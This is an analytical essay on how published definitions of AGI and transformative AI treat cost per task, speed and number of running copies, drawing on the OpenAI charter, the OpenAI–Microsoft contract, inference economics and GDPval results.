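# How definitions of AGI and transformative AI treat speed, cost and number of copies

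## Three quantities a definition can fix or leave open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, though definitions differ in the details. Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by the size of its effect on the world, usually in comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Published definitions of AGI mostly concern how well a system must perform and over how wide a range of tasks. Many leave open what a task may cost, how long it may take, and how many copies of the system must be able to run at once. Two equally capable deployments can differ in these quantities by factors of thousands or millions, and much of what people want to know about AGI, such as when it will affect wages, depends on them.

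### What people use the definitions for

Forecasters need to define AGI for a predicted date to mean something. The forecasting site Metaculus runs a question titled *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, and in late 2026 the combined forecast of its roughly 1,900 forecasters was 15 April 2030. That date is for meeting the question's own criteria, and an equally reasonable set of criteria could give a different date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, advises decision-makers that AGI is "a family of related concepts with different strategic implications".

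For years, Microsoft's contractual rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, which OpenAI's charter describes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the terms announced in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until AGI, and its share of OpenAI's revenue lasted until an independent panel of experts verified AGI. Quartz (2026), citing a CNBC source, put that share at 20%. The two companies dropped this arrangement in April 2026. According to Microsoft's announcement, payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so they no longer depend on whether AGI has been reached.

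Safety commitments use milestones as triggers. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) pairs levels of capability with levels of protection for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. It recommends exceptional security for a model that can do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". A model that could do the same research at a hundred times the cost would not qualify. OpenAI's 2018 charter has a looser trigger. It promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it instead. The commentary *Their principles* points out that this promise is missing from OpenAI's newer statement of principles.

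People use the term "AGI" most loosely in public claims. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Listeners therefore cannot tell whether the two men meant that such a system exists somewhere at some price, or that an employer could put millions of copies to work.

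### Cost per task, wall-clock speed and instance count

Cost per task is the total spent on running the AI to complete one task to the required standard, including failed attempts but excluding the cost of training the system. Failed attempts can make up most of this cost. For example, if each attempt costs $20 and one in five succeeds, the expected cost per task is $100, plus the cost of identifying the successful attempt.

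Wall-clock speed is how quickly a model finishes a task, in elapsed time, compared with a person doing the same task. It is easy to confuse with the rate at which the model produces text. A model that writes fifty times faster than a person takes just as long if it has to write fifty times as much, for example because its first forty-nine attempts fail.

Instance count is the number of copies that can run at the same time on the available hardware. Adding copies and raising speed both increase the work done in a year. They are interchangeable for work that divides neatly, so fifty copies at human speed do as much as one copy at fifty times human speed. Speed matters more when someone is waiting for a job that can't be divided, because only the fast copy can finish ten hours of human work in twelve minutes.

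Estimates of how much work an AI company's hardware could do often merge the two. One example is *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the research group Epoch AI. It estimates that OpenAI's models handled about 19 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day in 2025. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so the daily total is equivalent to some 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, might not accomplish as much as a human one, so Epoch also made an estimate based on how many tokens GPT-5 needs for a task. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches, Epoch arrived at a median of 7 million workers,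 with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The width of that interval reflects how little anyone outside the company could know. The figure counts "digital workers", which Epoch defines as units of human work on tasks that the AI can already do, and Epoch concedes in a footnote that it glossed over how fast the systems run. Seven million digital workers could therefore be 7 million copies at human speed or 140,000 copies at 50 times human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives speed and number of copies separately. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing resources to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The next section explains why cost, speed and number of copies vary so much, and how a developer can trade one for another.

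### An old gap

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about arms races. Gubrud meant machines that equal or outdo the human brain "in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can serve wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. This original definition included speed, but it meant the speed of the brain rather than the time taken to complete a task. A machine could run faster than neurons and still take longer than a person to plan a battle.

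Gubrud's definition does not mention cost or copies, but the paragraphs just after it discuss both. He wrote that such a machine could be copied without twenty years of schooling, "in numbers limited only by manufacturing capabilities". Citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, he expected computers to overtake brains "on a per-cost basis" within a few decades. He argued that people, who tire, make mistakes and resist senseless wars, had limited military production during the Cold War, and that a general replacement for the brain would remove that limit. Cost and copies were central to this argument because a single, very expensive machine would not have removed the limit.

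Later writers kept the term but mostly dropped speed from its definition. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) reviewed nine definitions, including Gubrud's, in *Position*, the paper that set out Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI". They objected to "complexity" in Gubrud's definition because they thought a definition should concern what a system can do, not how brain-like it is. They did not comment on "speed".

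The clearest treatment of cost is *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015), a short note by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. Grace complained that people used "human-level AI" for two things: a machine that replicates human cognitive behaviour at any cost, and one that does so for what a human would cost. She argued that the any-cost machine could plausibly come years earlier and "should arguably not be nearly as economically exciting". People often imagined both arriving together, seemingly because they had never distinguished the two.

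On a companion page, AI Impacts (2014) raised two questions that a definition ought to answer: whether an AI is human-level if it reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year, and whether it must be on sale in some particular quantity or price range. AI Impacts did not choose one sense of "human-level", because each suits different problems. The any-cost sense suits questions about how people will react to such a machine, or whether it would acquire resources by illicit means and cause destruction. The human-cost sense suits questions about replacing workers, very fast economic growth, and AI development that speeds itself up by legitimate means.

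The length of the gap between the two machines is much less certain. Grace gave no estimate. AI Impacts noted that few existing applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short delay. But it added that an early system might also be far slower, and concluded that it was hard to infer anything useful about the delay. More recent prices show that the gap can close completely. Epoch estimated that an hour of debugging, for which a software engineer earns $50 to $100, cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5. However, this is the price of a task the model can already do, while Grace's argument was about the cost of the first success.

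### Stated, implied, absorbed, silent

A definition can treat each quantity in one of four ways.

- Stated: the definition names a threshold. The 2016 and 2022 Expert Surveys on Progress in AI defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a wording that AI Impacts records.
- Implied: the test procedure imposes a threshold. The Metaculus criteria, which Manifold's copy of the question reproduces, include a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose the machine, and a system that needed a day for each reply would fail however good its replies were.
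- Absorbed: the required outcome depends on the quantity. According to press reports that Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, collected, a 2023 agreement set AGI at systems able to generate profits of about $100 billion, which no system could do if it cost more to run than customers would pay.
- Silent: the definition leaves the quantity open. "Competent AGI", in the scheme of Morris and colleagues, performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, with no price, time limit or number of copies attached.

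Each label applies to a single quantity, so one definition can have different labels for speed, cost and copies. The HLMI wording states a cost and leaves speed and copies open. Gubrud's definition loosely states a speed and leaves cost open. Google's research-automation level states a cost, and because the AI must replace "any team", it also presupposes enough copies, or enough speed, to do a team's work.

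Implied and absorbed thresholds can look alike because the text gives no number for either. A reader can work out an implied threshold beforehand, but not an absorbed one. A definition that requires two hours of conversation implies a fairly definite minimum speed. One that requires a profit of $100 billion implies no definite threshold for speed, cost or number of copies, since a company might earn that from a modest number of very valuable jobs or an enormous number of cheap ones. The same is true of other definitions based on outcomes, such as the 10% growth in world output that METR's *AGI*, a short briefing from an AI evaluation group, lists beside the profit figure.

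### Three deployments of one system

A hypothetical case lets us compare definitions on equal terms. Suppose a task takes a professional 10 hours and costs $600. One AI system does it exactly as well as the professional, and its owner can run it in three ways. Deployment A is expensive and slow, and runs as a single copy. Deployment B matches the professional's price and speed, and runs as 100,000 copies. Deployment C is cheap and fast, and runs as many copies.

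The number of tasks each deployment completes in a year is

tasks per year = instances × 8,760 ÷ hours per task,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, on the assumption that the machines never stop. A professional who works 2,000 hours a year completes 200 such tasks, so dividing by 200 turns tasks into years of human work. Multiplying the tasks by the cost of each gives yearly spending.

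| | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | $60,000 | $600 | $6 |
| Time per task | 100 hours | 10 hours | 12 minutes |
| Instances | 1 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Tasks per year | about 88 | about 88 million | 438 billion |
| Equivalent workers | about 0.4 | 438,000 | about 2.2 billion |
| Yearly spending | about $5.3 million | about $53 billion | about $2.6 trillion |

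Deployment A costs $5.3 million a year and does less than half the work of one person. Deployment B runs 100,000 copies and does the work of 438,000 people, because each copy works nights and weekends. Deployment C completes five billion times as many tasks as A at one ten-thousandth of the cost per task, and the quality of each finished task is identical.

These figures are capacities, and C's is not a realistic prediction of output. At the professional's rate, 438 billion tasks would cost about $263 trillion, and nobody has that much of one kind of work to assign. The formula also assumes that tasks are independent. Where each task needs the result of the one before, extra copies are useless and only speed helps. A chain of 100 tasks would take Deployment A almost 14 months, B about six weeks and C 20 hours.

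The numbers are round, but some are close to real ones. The professional's $60 an hour falls within the range that Epoch used for a software engineer. B's 438,000 workers are near the bottom of Epoch's interval for OpenAI in 2025, and are about a fifth of the 2.1 million people who work for the world's largest employer. C is about seven times the top of that interval.

In Grace's terms, A is a machine that can do the work regardless of cost, and B is one that can do it at the price of a human. Grace had no name for C, which does the work at a hundredth of the professional's price and in a fiftieth of the time. A definition based only on quality of work counts either all three as AGI or none of them.

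## How cost, speed and copies trade against one another

A trained model's speed and price depend on which chips run it, how many chips there are and how many users share them. The same choices determine how many copies can run at once. Providers now sell some of these choices separately. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, lists a standard price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. "Fast mode" costs twice as much and runs up to 2.5 times as fast. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Fast mode*, it is the same model in a different configuration, and the quality stays the same. Customers who can wait pay less for batch processing, which Anthropic's rate card lists at half the standard price for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

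The premium for speed changes quickly. Anthropic's first fast mode, launched in February 2026, cost six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed (Willison, 2026). A fast mode can also use a different model. Goedecke pointed out in *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference* that OpenAI's first version produced more than 1,000 tokens a second by substituting a less capable model. OpenAI's current version speeds up GPT-5.6 Sol itself by up to 2.5 times (OpenAI, *Fast mode for API Customers*).

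### Sharing a chip

Language models write one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which for a single user takes far longer than the arithmetic that follows. But after each read, the processor can use the weights to compute the next token for hundreds of conversations, a technique called batching.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a paper from Epoch AI, starts with the simplest case, a model on one chip:

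time per token = the larger of (size of weights ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × parameters × users ÷ arithmetic speed)

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read its memory. The cost per token is the rent for the time the chip spends reading its memory, divided by the number of users sharing the chip.

A model with 8 billion parameters fills 16 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip can read 3.3 terabytes a second. Reading the parameters therefore takes about 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one user takes about 16 microseconds. Roughly 300 users fit in a batch before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Adding users up to that point lowers the cost per token without slowing anyone, but adding more slows everyone and doesn't lower the cost any further.

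Real systems slow down sooner, partly because the chip must also read each conversation's stored context, which users can't share. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured the effect with an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100. At one request per second, a million output tokens cost $7.60, and 99% of requests took 7 milliseconds per token or less. At 100 requests per second, the cost fell to $0.31, but the time per token rose to 76 milliseconds and the typical wait for the first token rose from 38 milliseconds to 2.6 seconds. Most of the saving was already there at 25 requests per second, when the cost was $0.37 and the time per token was 38 milliseconds.

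Models that use only part of their weights for each token need larger batches, because each user adds less arithmetic while the chip still has to read nearly all the weights. Reiner Pope, the head of the chip start-up MatX, estimated in a blackboard lecture (Dwarkesh, *Reiner Pope*) that a model like DeepSeek's needs about 2,000 conversations per batch to use its hardware well, and that running without batches can cost a thousand times as much. He compared a batch to a train that leaves whether or not it is full. One leaves about every 20 milliseconds, roughly the time a chip takes to read its entire memory once.

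### Splitting a model over more chips

A provider can generate each token faster by splitting the model across several chips, so that each chip reads only its share of the weights. The chips must then combine their partial results about four times in each layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so it needs about 320 exchanges per token. Each exchange takes only microseconds, but the time increases with the number of chips.

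This delay limits speed however much money is spent. In a simple version of Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B reaches its maximum of 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s. Beyond that, the extra waiting outweighs the time saved on reading. The same formula gives about 160 tokens a second for 100 chips, and about 24 for a single chip, if a single chip could hold the model. The fastest commercial provider using Nvidia chips in 2024 served the model at about 150 tokens a second.

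Erdil's full model also accounts for limits on network bandwidth, the extra computation that long conversations need, and models that use only part of their weights for each token. It calculates the speed each user gets and the cost per token for many combinations of chip count and batch size, assuming each H100 rents for $2 an hour. The best combinations form a frontier, along which a provider can't raise the speed without raising the cost per token.

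In one result, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, reaches a top speed of 215 tokens a second when 14 chips serve a single user. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $36 per million tokens. A more economical arrangement uses 54 chips to serve 247 users at once, giving each of them 116 tokens a second at $1.10 per million. Moving from the second arrangement to the first makes output 1.9 times faster for each user but multiplies the cost per token by more than 30. Both sets of figures assume speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Erdil notes that without network delay, each doubling of the cost per token could allow four times the speed, indefinitely.

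The same figures show that fewer copies can run at higher speeds. The 54 chips can run 247 copies at 116 tokens a second, or three copies at 215. Any estimate of how many copies a developer could run therefore depends on the assumed speed, including the estimates based on training compute in the section on growth and danger.

Erdil's numbers are for H100s and fairly short texts. With 100,000 tokens of context, he calculates that another model, Mistral Large 2, would cost about $6 per million output tokens just for re-reading that context. Newer hardware improves the whole frontier, and he estimates that each generation of Nvidia chips raises speed by about 25% at a given cost. Getting from Deployment B to Deployment C in the previous section would take improvements of this kind, because C is both cheaper and faster, which no choice of batch size can achieve.

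### Buying quality with longer reasoning

Fast mode changes how quickly tokens arrive. Providers also let customers change how many tokens the model generates, usually through a setting called "effort", which controls how much it reasons before and while it acts. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second at $40 per million. A 1,000-token answer costs 4 cents and takes 10 seconds, while a 50,000-token answer costs $2 and takes more than eight minutes. If only the longer answer is correct, the model can do the task for $2 but not for 4 cents.

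*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tracked how scores rise with spending. GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to rebuild 30 programs, each from its documentation and a working copy, and was scored on the share of hidden tests that each rebuilt program passed. The model worked either as a single agent or as an agent that could delegate to subagents, which are further copies of the model.

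| Spending per program | One agent | Agent with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 62.6% | 0% |
| $3 | 67.6% | 0% |
| Until the agent stopped | 76.2% (average $5.69) | 77.4% (average $18.32) |

With a $3 limit, one arrangement passes two-thirds of the tests and the other passes none, because its parts don't yet form a working program. Without a limit, they are almost equal. A score from this test therefore means little without the budget. Anthropic labels some of Fable 5.2's scores by effort, such as 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode at "Xhigh effort", but an effort level isn't an amount of money or time.

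Spending more per attempt can lower the cost per task. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares models by the expected cost of one correct answer. Reasoning models were the cheapest for complex quantitative problems, despite their higher price per token, while small models were the cheapest for basic ones.

### Three meanings of "ten copies"

Ten copies might make ten attempts at one task, divide one project between them, or do ten unrelated jobs.

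Making several attempts and keeping the best is called best-of-k sampling, where k is the number of attempts. In the previous section's example, an attempt costs $20 and one in five succeeds. If each attempt takes an hour, a copy that keeps trying until it succeeds needs five hours and $100 on average. Ten copies working at once cost $200, finish within the hour, and have an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Parallel attempts can therefore shorten the wait for a success, though never below the length of one attempt. This calculation assumes that the attempts fail independently, but all ten may fail in the same way if the model lacks some piece of knowledge. Someone also has to recognise the good result, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check and hard for a business plan. A test that allows only one attempt, as the Metaculus criteria do, rules out best-of-k sampling.

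Dividing a project among agents can shorten it. Suppose a ten-hour job consists of one hour of planning, eight hours of work that splits into equal parts, and one hour of assembly. Eight agents finish it in three hours. Eighty agents need two hours and six minutes, and no number of agents can finish in under two hours. If the parts are uneven, the job takes longer because assembly has to wait for the slowest part. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) says that "launching more subagents does not shorten an unbalanced critical path", where the critical path is the longest chain of work that has to happen in order. Dividing a project also creates extra work, because each agent has to learn its way around the project and someone has to fix the conflicts between their results. *SquidAgent* (2026) describes how this extra work can make a parallel run slower than a sequential one.

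In practice, subagents often save little time or even add to it. Lyu and colleagues found that subagents cut the average time from 27 to 19 minutes on one benchmark, where the tests check each module separately, but at 3.8 times the cost. On the program-rebuilding tasks, they saved no time and cost 3.2 times as much. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial coding agents on 354 tasks, with and without subagents. Subagents multiplied token use by 1.4 to 3.3 and slightly slowed the runs on most benchmarks.

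In one of their cases, an agent had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. It spent 17.5 minutes on shared code, then assigned the remaining commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them. Only two reported back before the deadline, so the agent never assembled or tested the whole program, which passed 92 of 440 tests. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, but running a thousand instances doesn't necessarily finish a project a thousand times faster.

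Copies that work on separate tasks complete more tasks but don't make any single task faster. In Deployment B, 100,000 copies finish 100,000 ten-hour tasks in ten hours, but each customer still waits ten hours for a result. The extra copies would help a firm clear a backlog of insurance claims sooner, but a patient waiting for one diagnosis would benefit only if it had been held up in a queue. Because these copies don't need to coordinate and the provider can serve them in the same batch, their output comes closest to the simple multiplication used in most estimates of "digital workers".

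### Steps that have to wait for earlier results

Work is hard to divide when each step depends on the result of the one before. A programmer hunting a bug, for example, chooses the next test after seeing the last one fail. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on the same computing budget. In financial analysis, which can be split into separate questions, the best team did 81% better than the single agent. In a planning game where each move depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse.

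Some of this dependence may be a mathematical property of the problem rather than a failing of present agents. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that several kinds of problem are inherently serial, including simulating many bodies that pull on one another, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions. If so, parallel computing could not skip the intermediate steps without giving up correctness. The paper adds that its claim is about the hardest cases of each problem, so most everyday cases might still be split into parallel parts, and that an approximate answer found in parallel may be good enough.

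A faster copy shortens serial work, but only the part it does itself. Suppose a research project has 100 steps, each with 10 minutes of reasoning followed by a 10-minute experiment whose result determines the next step. At standard speed, the project takes a little over 33 hours. Reasoning 2.5 times as fast cuts that to about 23 hours, and even instant reasoning would leave almost 17 hours of experiments. Extra copies could help only by preparing for results that haven't come in yet, and most of that preparation would be wasted.

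## OpenAI's definition by economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The definition doesn't specify a speed, cost or number of copies. But a reader could easily take "outperform" or "economically valuable" to include cost, which changes which systems count as AGI.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

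"Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs a person at every step, but the charter doesn't specify how much human help is allowed. In *The OpenAI Mission*, OpenAI co-founders Brockman and Sutskever instead wrote "automated systems" and imagined a computer working "with minimal human input". Human input affects cost because paying someone to check a machine's work can cost far more than running the machine.

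The phrase "outperform humans" does not specify which humans. Morris and colleagues thought OpenAI's threshold best matched "Exceptional AGI" in their scheme, one level above "Expert", which requires a system to reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Journalists often use a lower threshold. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as doing most such work "as well or better than a human", so a system that only matched humans would qualify.

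The charter doesn't specify whether "most" is measured by number of tasks or by pay. Suppose an economy has ten tasks, six that pay $50 and four that pay $500. A system that can do only the six lower-paid ones can do most of the tasks but only 13% of the work by pay. The charter also doesn't exclude physical work, but Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that it did not have robots in mind.

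Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that the phrase "economically valuable work" contains "a value judgement". Morris and colleagues add that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear market value. The definition also depends on when the work is valued. If machines cut the price of a task from $600 to $6, that task makes up a smaller part of the economy unless demand for it grows a hundredfold. A system could master one kind of work after another without reaching "most", because each kind loses value once the system masters it. Valuing the work at prices from before the machines arrived would avoid this, but the charter doesn't say which date's prices to use.

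OpenAI also uses a definition with no economic test. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

### Three readings of "outperform"

A system might outperform people by producing better work, better work for the money, or more work in total. Deployments A, B and C do their task exactly as well as the professional, but outperforming means doing better. So suppose that the system's work is slightly better than a professional's in most kinds of paid work.

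| Reading of "outperform" | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better output per dollar | No: 100 times the price | Barely: slightly better work at the same price | Yes: a hundredth of the price |
| More output in total | No: less than one person | No: equal to 438,000 workers | Yes: equal to 2.2 billion workers |

The last row compares each deployment with the workforce of a large country. B would also pass if the comparison were with a single small profession, but even C would fall short if it were with all workers worldwide.

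The first reading matches ordinary usage, since people say that a chess program outperforms a grandmaster without asking what its computer cost. The second fits "economically valuable" better. If work matters because someone pays for it, the cost of doing it should matter too. The third fits the charter's concern with all of humanity, since one slow copy at $60,000 a task would change very little for most people.

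Brockman and Sutskever came close to addressing the question when they described a network of computerised doctors offering excellent diagnoses "for very low cost and accessible to everyone", which is Deployment C applied to medicine. But they gave this as an example of the good AGI could do, and left low cost out of the definition. Adding the phrase "better and more cheaply", from the surveys of AI researchers, would have settled the question in favour of the second reading.

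### When OpenAI would have to stop competing

In its charter, OpenAI promises to help a rival that comes close to AGI first instead of competing with it, but only if the rival is a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project". The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, so when the promise takes effect depends on what counts as success.

Suppose forecasters correctly expect a rival to first run Deployment A in January 2030. If "outperform" means better output, the promise takes effect in January 2028. If it means better output per dollar, the rival succeeds only when the cost per task has fallen a hundredfold, from $60,000 to $600. If the cost falls tenfold each year, the rival succeeds in January 2032 and the promise takes effect two years earlier, in the month Deployment A first runs. If the cost falls threefold each year, the promise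 takes effect in early 2032. If "outperform" means more output in total, the date also depends on how quickly the rival can obtain chips.

The charter's promise is meant to avoid "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". That purpose favours the earliest date, because developers would be racing well before the first success became cheap. Still, a company that wanted to keep competing could choose a later reading without contradicting the text. Even if everyone agreed on what "outperform" means, OpenAI would keep some discretion, because it would also have to judge whether the rival was safety-conscious, and the charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements".

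OpenAI's newer statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), omits this promise but makes a looser one. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects periods when the company will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The newer promise can be applied without a definition of AGI, but it includes no odds or time limit, so outsiders would find it hard to show that OpenAI had broken it.

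### The contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft made large sums depend on the definition of AGI. In a 2019 statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI said that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The deal did not cover AGI itself. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide for years when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it might do so prematurely. A less demanding reading of OpenAI's charter would have freed the company from its obligations sooner, so Microsoft had an interest in a stricter reading that would protect it for longer.

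The 2023 agreement reportedly added the $100 billion threshold. The Information, citing documents OpenAI had given investors, reported that $100 billion was the maximum profit due to OpenAI's earliest investors, and that AGI required systems with "the ability to generate" that amount. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the threshold as an addition to a test much like the charter's, so a company couldn't have met the definition with one very profitable but narrow product. Neither company mentions the figure in its public announcements of the later terms.

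A profit test absorbs cost and scale. Suppose that each deployment sells its ten-hour task at the professional's price of $600.

- Deployment A spends $60,000 on each task and loses $59,400.
- Deployment B spends $600 and earns nothing, however many copies run.
- Deployment C spends $6 and keeps $594. It would reach $100 billion after about 168 million tasks, which is less than four hours of work at full capacity.

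Deployment B does the work of 438,000 professionals and still fails. If customers paid 20% more because it works through the night, it would make about $10.5 billion a year and pass after nine and a half years. The result for C depends on competition as well as on the system. If a rival matched its quality and pushed the price down to $7, C would need 100 billion tasks to earn the same profit, almost a quarter of its yearly capacity. At $6 it would never earn that profit, even though the low price would spread its effects much further. "Ability to generate" might mean that the system need not have earned the money yet, but judging that ability still requires forecasting prices, demand and competition.

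New terms announced in October 2025 required an expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also reduced what Microsoft would lose after a declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. The companies didn't say in the announcement what the panel would test. In a joint statement in February 2026, which Willison also quotes, they said that the contractual definition was unchanged. If the $100 billion threshold was still in the contract, the experts would have had to assess OpenAI's earning power as well as its technology.

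The panel never had to decide. On 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published the new principles, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the switch to payments that are capped in total and don't depend on technological progress. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison inferred from it that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman supported that inference in September. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that the technology writer Siegler quotes.

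In seven years, the companies went from an undefined term to a profit figure, then to a panel, and finally to fixed dates. This suggests that the charter's wording was too vague to support a contract, but the companies had other reasons to renegotiate. The April deal also let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, and the companies said they wanted "flexibility, certainty" in general.

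### GDPval

OpenAI has also tried to measure economically valuable work directly. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) had professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turn real pieces of their work into 1,320 tasks for AI models. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output, then selected 44 mostly digital occupations with high total pay. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Each task is a request, usually with reference files, for a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

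Experts in the same occupation judge quality by comparing two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional, and saying which is better or calling it a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues did this for 220 of the tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. A comparison often took more than an hour. Two experts judging the same work agreed 71% of the time. The graders could sometimes tell which piece came from a model, partly because OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

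Time and cost don't affect this score. The researchers reported them separately, for OpenAI's models only. A professional took 404 minutes on average, at a cost of $361. GPT-5 was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper, which works out at about four and a half minutes and 76 cents. But those figures cover only the model's own work. An expert needed another 109 minutes, at a cost of $86, to review the result, and experts judged GPT-5's work better than the professional's only 39% of the time. If the professional redoes the task whenever the model doesn't win, then

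expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

For GPT-5 this gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The 90-fold advantage shrinks to 1.12.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 12.5% | 39.0% |
| Model's work alone | 327 times faster, 5,172 times cheaper | 90 times faster, 474 times cheaper |
| One attempt, review, redo if needed | 0.87 times the speed, 1.11 times the cost | 1.12 times faster, 1.18 times cheaper |
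| Repeated attempts, each with a review | 0.46 times the speed, 1.89 times the cost | 1.39 times faster, 1.63 times cheaper |

GPT-4o, an older model, was by far the cheaper of the two models to run, yet using it cost more than having the professional do the work without it. Nearly all of that cost came from checking and redoing its work. Better models alone can't remove the need for checking. If an expert spent 109 minutes checking each result, even a model that won every comparison would be only 3.6 times faster and 4.2 times cheaper than the professional. To do much better, an employer would have to leave some work unchecked, which "highly autonomous" also seems to require.

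These estimates underrate the model in some ways. A professional may be able to use work that is slightly worse than their own, and "acceptable but subpar" was the most common verdict when experts re-examined GPT-5's losses. Reviewers also get faster with practice, and the calculation leaves out the time supervisors spend reviewing human work. But the estimates also overrate the model by ignoring the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic if used, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. One such mistake could cost more than many successful tasks save.

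Scores have risen quickly since then. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reported that GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons, compared with 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If ties count as successes, and reviewing and running costs stay as they were for GPT-5, a success rate of 84.9% would make the work about 2.3 times faster and 2.6 times cheaper when the model makes one attempt and its output is reviewed.

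On the first reading of "outperform", 84.9% is strong evidence that AI has reached or is close to the charter's threshold for this kind of work. It is weaker evidence about "most economically valuable work", because GDPval leaves out manual labour and tasks that depend on talking to other people, and its instructions specify exactly what to produce. GPT-5 did worse when those instructions were cut to 42% of their original length, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

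OpenAI's later launches make the comparison with people harder to follow. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported results on a GDPval variant called GDPval-AA as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760. These scores rank the models against each other but don't show how often either beats a professional. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September launch page, have no GDPval score. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called this an odd omission, given Brockman's claims about AGI.

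The cost comparisons changed in the same way. Brockman argued at the Astra launch that customers should care about "the price per task" and not the price per token. OpenAI said Astra's cost per completed software task was about 57% lower than its predecessor's. That figure doesn't show whether Astra costs less than a programmer, which the second reading of the charter requires.

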